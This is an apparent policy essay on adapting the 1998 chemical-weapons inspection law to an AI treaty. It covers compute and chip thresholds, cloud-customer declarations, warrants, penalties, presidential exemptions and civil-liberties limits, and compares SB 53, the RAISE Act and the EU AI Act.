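They expect that cheaters could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, but it is uncertain how well they would work because people can stay silent or lie.

Several of these methods would need new legislation. Someone has to enter a data center to install a network device, and the owner must be legally required to leave it alone afterward. Features built into chips may need software updates, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install them. Whistleblowers need protection from employers who want to fire or sue them.

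Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate with verification a violation in itself. They are writing about treaty members, but section 306 of the 1998 act applies the same idea to companies.

Until better technology is ready, monitoring may require more access for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often replace them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that study, inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and audit a site's security.

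In the longer run, remote monitoring could make visits less frequent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom treaty members sent to check each other. For AI, the researchers propose continuous monitoring first, with site visits after anomalies or at members' request, and routine visits to the most important facilities.

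They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no country would have to accuse another. This could make it easier to get a US warrant, because the government could show a judge the monitoring data without exposing a foreign spy. But Congress would first have to decide which anomalies justify a search.

### What existing AI laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both mainly require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers to investigate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and other widely used AI tools.

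| Law | Does it punish false statements? | Does it punish refused access? | Maximum penalty | Rights for international inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if materially false or misleading and about matters such as catastrophic risk | No, because it creates no right to inspect | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | Yes, in connection with its safety and reporting duties | No general offense of refusing an inspection | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
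| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Yes, if a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request | Yes, if a company refuses access to a model for an evaluation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

SB 53 is clearer about false statements than the 1998 act. It bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they follow their own safety plans, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban matters because section 1001 might not cover a false report that a company sent only to California officials if no federal agency had authority over the matter.

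Neither state law would help much with a treaty. Both impose civil penalties, which the states' attorneys general enforce. California also could not authorize inspectors to enter a data center in Texas or Virginia, even if its owner had its headquarters in San Francisco.

The European law comes closer to what a treaty would need. Article 91 lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including the source code, through software connections or other technical means. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies that intentionally or negligently fail to comply with these demands. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026.

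Article 92 covers access to models, though, and does not give evaluators a right to enter a data center and count chips. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and one could conceivably come from an international organization. But that expert would work for the Commission and would have no separate right to demand access or report to other governments.

### Bills and proposals

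Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest AI systems to take part in a federal testing program and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not provide for international inspectors.

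Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report AI security problems or violations of the law. That would support one of the verification methods closest to ready. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

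Sacks has a point about incentives, since a large company like Anthropic could afford compliance costs that might seriously harm a smaller competitor. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but it does not show that voluntary access would work. Amodei wants a law even though Anthropic has already signed the White House accord.

Evaluators inside the labs could make treaty inspections easier. They would know the labs' systems, could spot misleading answers, and might accompany international inspectors as BIS staff do at chemical plants. But a Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American evaluator's word alone, so a treaty would probably need its own inspectors and a law that let them in.

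Britain has a broader international proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30, 2026, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The plan so far is for shared principles and does not include a right for foreign inspectors to enter private sites.

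American support is uncertain. The US delegation to a February 2026 summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States might accept general principles more readily than inspections, but principles alone would leave companies free to refuse independent checks.

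Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. That order makes sense while the Compact is only a statement of aims. If it grew into a treaty with inspections, Britain would do better to do as it did in the 1990s, when Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

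## How would the model have to change for AI companies?

For an AI treaty, Congress could keep the basic design of the 1998 act, in which companies file declarations, inspectors visit, a judge rules on any refusal, and companies that still refuse are penalized. Most of the details would have to change, because the act was written for chemicals measured by weight and evidence found inside the plant, and its fines would barely affect a large AI company. Published AI proposals are detailed on who should be covered and what inspectors should see, but much less so on warrants, compensation and penalties for refusal, so the best guide on those points is inference from the two existing laws.

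### What would replace the list of chemicals?

A chemical company can tell whether it must file a declaration by checking a list and weighing its output. For AI companies, lawmakers could base the requirement on the number of chips a company holds, the computing power it uses to train a model, or what the finished model can do in tests.

Scher and colleagues use the first two measures in their draft treaty. Its limit of 16 H100s applies to chips that are in the same building, have fast connections to each other or work together on one task. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

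Anthropic proposes a much higher threshold for a domestic safety law in a framework released in June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to the largest models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill uses the same computing threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

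| What triggers the duty | Proposed line | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held (Scher and colleagues) | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Covers many chips doing harmless work |
| Computing power used in training (Scher and colleagues) | Approval above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Becomes too lenient as training methods improve |
| Computing power and company size (Anthropic) | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Misses smaller companies |
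| Model capability | None yet | Nobody can reliably predict it before training |

Anthropic's test would not work for this treaty. Every new model the test covers would be at least ten times over the threshold for the draft's ban, and the test would miss a small company that trained a banned model on 1,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, since dangerous capabilities are the underlying concern. But a company cannot be sure what a model will do until the model is trained, so it could break such a law unknowingly. A company does know how many chips it owns, so chip counts are probably the best trigger for declarations and inspections. The computing power used in a training run could determine whether that run needs approval.

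Any limit on computing power will need frequent updates. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁴ run does today (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴). The draft restricts research to slow this trend. It also lets the head of the new international body change the thresholds immediately in urgent cases, for up to 30 days without further approval.

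American criminal law could not safely follow those changes automatically. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court treated later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol as international commitments, not as binding American law. Congress could instead tell an agency to adopt each new threshold by emergency regulation, and apply penalties only after the agency had published the regulation.

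### Cloud providers and their customers

Data center owners often rent their chips to other companies and may not know what those companies are computing. Scher and colleagues suggest that the operator of each monitored site could declare what its chips are doing. That works well for a company training models on its own chips, but an operator that rents them out might only be repeating what its customers told it.

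Judging by the chemical regulations, a fairer rule would require each company to declare what it is in a position to know. The cloud provider would report its chips, where they are, who rented them, and for how long. The customer would report its training runs.

Only the customer can add up work spread across several providers. If it used 4 × 10²¹ operations at each of three providers, each would see a run well below the draft's approval threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²² would exceed it. The customer should therefore be liable for failing to declare the run, and the providers only for false or missing records of their own. Inspectors could compare the customer's declarations with the providers' and investigate any mismatch.

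### What would inspectors need to see?

Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Inspectors would need the site's records to find out what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center could log all its work and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a banned training run.

The records would have to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 280,000 chip-hours at the training speed Scher and colleagues estimate, so a company could hide one if the records left out 4 percent of the month's chip-hours.

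A company could also falsify its logs. To catch this, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. They would need the company's code, training data and saved copies of the model. The draft treaty already requires companies to open their code and data for training runs that need approval. Inspectors would work under supervision, a log would record what they looked at, and they could not take storage devices or data out of the building.

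The 1998 act excludes research and personnel data from inspections "unless required by the Convention". Chemical inspectors can usually do without such data, but the same exclusion would cause trouble in AI inspections, because a company could classify its training code as research data and its staff list as personnel data. An AI treaty should therefore list the records that inspectors may demand, so that a company could not use the exclusion to withhold them.

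Staff may know about work that the records leave out. Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and each researcher's own government could supervise. They would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped employees from reporting violations. An American law could forbid companies from punishing or coaching interviewees. It should not criminalize refusing to answer, partly because of the Fifth Amendment.

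The closest existing arrangement is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a step toward meeting its commitment to give outsiders access similar to an employee's. If that goes well, it will show that a company can give outsiders this much access without serious leaks, though treaty inspectors from a rival country would be a harder test.

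### When the system runs in another country

A US warrant to search an office in San Francisco does not authorize a search of a data center in Norway. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping its part of any banned research.

American law could still reach many of the records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a communications or cloud provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. Congress could write a similar rule for the logs, code and models that AI companies' American offices control. Some countries' privacy laws might forbid the transfer, so the treaty should require its members to allow it.

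Inspectors would need access to the chips under the law of the country that hosts them, and might have none if that country had not joined the treaty. The reporting duties in the 1998 act cover only people and companies located in the United States, though its weapons ban also applies to Americans abroad. An AI law should extend the reporting duties to Americans abroad as well, so that an American company could not avoid declaring a training run by renting chips in a country outside the treaty. A false declaration would then be a crime in the United States even if inspectors could not visit the site.

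### What could justify a warrant?

The draft treaty's articles on monitoring and inspections do not mention warrants, so Congress would have to write the warrant rules itself. The draft provides for continuous monitoring, but under the 1998 act each warrant covers one inspection with a closing date. Congress could authorize longer warrants that a judge renews, perhaps every 90 days, as long as the site still holds enough chips.

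For occasional visits, a weighted lottery like the one for chemical plants should satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The weights could depend on the number of chips at a site and the time since the last visit.

A separate inspection lottery for each size of site would work better than a single lottery weighted by number of chips. Suppose a country has ten sites with 100,000 chips each and 200 sites with 1,000 each. If each site got one lottery ticket per 1,000 chips, the ten large sites would receive five of every six visits on average, even though satellites and power records already reveal them.

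A gap in a site's records would be a reason to suspect that particular site. The 2006 act is a better model here than the 1998 act because it accepts either neutral selection or specific evidence that a report is wrong as grounds for a warrant. Routine warrants under the 1998 act depend on how the OPCW chose the site.

### Do a few hours matter?

Delays matter more for AI than for chemicals. Under the chemical rules, a company has four hours to say whether it consents to an inspection. A site with 100,000 H100s could start a training run when the request arrived and pass the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

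Moving the evidence would be even faster. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection could send it elsewhere in under six minutes, and an employee could delete the logs in less time. A chemical plant would need much longer to take apart a reactor and clean up the residue.

Protecting the records before anyone asks for an inspection would help more than speeding up warrants, since even a warrant approved within an hour would come too late. A company could continuously send encrypted logs to an independent holder, and inspectors could open them only with consent or a warrant. Congress could also require companies to preserve everything as soon as they receive notice. The Stored Communications Act already lets the government make cloud and communications providers preserve records for 90 days while it seeks a court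 order.

### How large a penalty?

The daily fine in the 1998 act is far too small to deter the largest AI companies. The eCFR lists the current maximum as $48,119 a day, so refusing inspectors for a full year would cost at most about $17.6 million. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for the year. A year of fines would be about 0.012 percent of that amount.

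A fine based on worldwide revenue would grow with the company. Anthropic proposes such penalties, increasing with each violation, but they would apply to breaches of its own safety framework, not to refusing treaty inspectors. At 3 percent, the EU AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, a company with $200 billion in annual revenue could owe $6 billion, about 340 times as much as under the 1998 act. A startup with no revenue would owe nothing, so the law would also need a high fixed minimum.

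Courts might strike down very large fines for procedural violations. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to report when leaving the country. The Supreme Court ruled that this would violate the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. An AI company could make the same argument if it owed billions for delaying inspectors by one afternoon. Fines that increased with the length of the delay would be easier to defend.

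Prison may worry executives more than a fine on their company. The one-year maximum in the 1998 act seems too low for AI, because lying to the government would again carry up to five years and the 2006 act already sets five years for obstruction. The harder problem is proving who decided to refuse access. Congress could require a named senior executive to sign each declaration and answer each request for access, so that a company could not leave the decision to a site manager.

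The strongest sanction would be an order to stop using the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft requires this whenever the international body cannot verify that the chips comply with the rules. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they lasted four years, a company forced to leave them idle would lose about $2.1 million of their value every day, 44 times the daily fine. The order would also remove the main benefit of refusing, because the company could not finish a banned training run while it argued in court.

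American proposals for stopping AI systems set a high bar. Rijo reported that Anthropic's draft bill would let courts halt a model for 45 days. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That standard would be useless after a refused inspection, because the government would need the inspection to find out how dangerous the model was. Safety advocates complained more broadly that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it.

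For treaty inspections, refusing to obey a warrant should be enough to justify a stop order. A judge could limit the order to the chips named in the warrant, hold a hearing within days and lift the order once inspectors got in. Hospitals and other essential users might need time to move their work elsewhere, so the company could keep serving them under supervision.

The law should also not reward delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline, pointing out that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. An inspection law with the same default would let a company avoid inspection by overwhelming inspectors with paperwork.

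### What would companies get in return?

An AI company could lose far more from an inspection than a chemical company, because a thief who copied its best model would have the finished product. The draft treaty instructs inspectors to protect commercial secrets, but it would also require companies' governments to give the international body copies of models from approved training runs on request. The body would then have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, these provisions would entitle the Chinese government to an American company's model and training records.

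The loss would be limited at first, since the draft allows new models only if they are small by today's standards. Even so, Congress would have good reason to demand a different rule. The international body could receive conclusions instead of files, while the models stay at the company's site. Scher and Thiergart describe chips with secure areas that run only software both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. They warn that today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

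The 1998 act gives companies some other protections that would suit AI. A company can help prepare for negotiations on the agreement that sets out what inspectors may see at its site. It can also ask the Defense Department to help it get ready for an inspection, and some small businesses get this help free. For AI, such help could include separating customers' data from the records inspectors need.

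The chemical law's compensation rules would be harder to copy. A court hearing a claim under that law considers whether similar technology appeared elsewhere soon after the inspection, but this is weaker evidence of a leak in AI, where rivals often catch up quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the United States. The government could pay billions for a discovery a competitor made on its own. Congress could still make the government disprove well-supported claims, but cap the payment or require AI companies to insure against part of the loss.

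The 1998 act's mandatory sanctions on foreign governments that encourage leaks would also need to change. In an AI treaty led by the United States and China, one proven leak could force the President to choose between punishing China and waiving the law. Smaller penalties, such as expelling the inspectors responsible and suspending their government's access to model files, would be easier to use.

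Public reporting would help both companies and the treaty. Section 309 of the 1998 act requires an annual report to Congress on inspections, including their cost and any claims of lost trade secrets. It specifically requires details on inspections that were disrupted or delayed abroad, but not on those disrupted or delayed in the United States. An AI law should also require the report to give the number of refusals, warrants and penalties in the United States.

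### Should the President be able to refuse an inspection?

The President's power to deny chemical inspections on national security grounds would be much more dangerous in an AI treaty. Chips in a military data center can train the same models as chips in a commercial one, and the leading AI companies already work on classified military networks. Any government could move a banned project to a military site and turn inspectors away.

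The United States would also have to accept the same exception for China, and neither country could tell whether the other was hiding military secrets or a banned model. The nuclear exclusion caused less trouble because inspectors had little to find in the United States. An AI treaty, however, would be written largely to limit the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues would limit inspectors' access to sensitive sites rather than exempt those sites completely. Inspectors might rely more on automatic monitoring and have less physical access, but the international body would still have to confirm that nobody was using the chips for banned work. They acknowledge that other members might think the difference in treatment is unfair.

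The draft does give the United States and China something close to a veto, though, since each could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. That makes continuous monitoring more important, and a law that also let the President stop the monitoring would leave very little of the treaty intact.

Congress could narrow the exception to match. The President could deny entry to particular rooms or files, but would have to offer other evidence within a day, such as measurements of power use and data traffic. The denial would expire after a short period unless the President renewed it. If the evidence did not satisfy the inspectors, the chips would have to stay off. Military officials might reject even this. The treaty might then have to exclude a fixed number of chips in each country, too few to train a banned model in a reasonable time.

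### Surveillance, free speech and the burden on companies

Civil liberties advocates could object that a system for monitoring computers might be used to monitor people. Data centers hold private messages, medical questions and business plans, and a cloud company's consent to an inspection does not mean its customers agree. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, warn that it could expose sensitive information and centralize power unless governments restrain it.

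This is a serious objection to broad inspections, and the law should answer it with firm limits. Inspectors checking for banned training do not normally need to read what users type, so Congress could require a separate warrant for that. It could also ban using inspection records for immigration cases, tax investigations or ordinary policing. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the monitoring equipment.

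Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. That would concentrate power more than an inspection law would. But the argument depends on superintelligence being close, and it does not justify every power in their draft. For instance, the draft would let governments track where certain AI researchers work, which goes well beyond anything in the 1998 act and is not necessary for inspecting data centers.

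The restrictions on research also raise a free speech problem. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export rules on encryption. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code could be protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A researcher who faced prison for publishing a better training method could make a similar argument. An inspection law would be less vulnerable to such a challenge if it punished obstruction and false declarations and left any ban on research to a separate statute. A court could then strike down the ban without ending the inspections.

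AI companies have reasons to resist inspections. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, and those proposals do not even include foreign inspectors. Companies can reasonably fear that inspections will slow their work while less honest rivals abroad carry on. Amodei also opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The best answer is to make access reciprocal. If China stopped admitting inspectors, Congress could let the President suspend Chinese inspectors' access until China let inspectors back in.

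Cost is a stronger objection for small organizations than for large ones. A university or startup with 24 H100s would fall under the draft's declaration rule but could not afford a compliance department. Congress could require only a one-page form and occasional random visits for these organizations, and reserve continuous monitoring for sites that could finish a banned training run within months.

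Large companies might prefer to supervise themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race while its chief executive proposes rules for everyone. That is a good reason not to let companies choose their own inspectors or decide when a request for access is reasonable. Under the chemical rules, the American official leading the escort team decides whether a request is reasonable. An AI law could give the same job to a government official with the technical staff to judge such requests.
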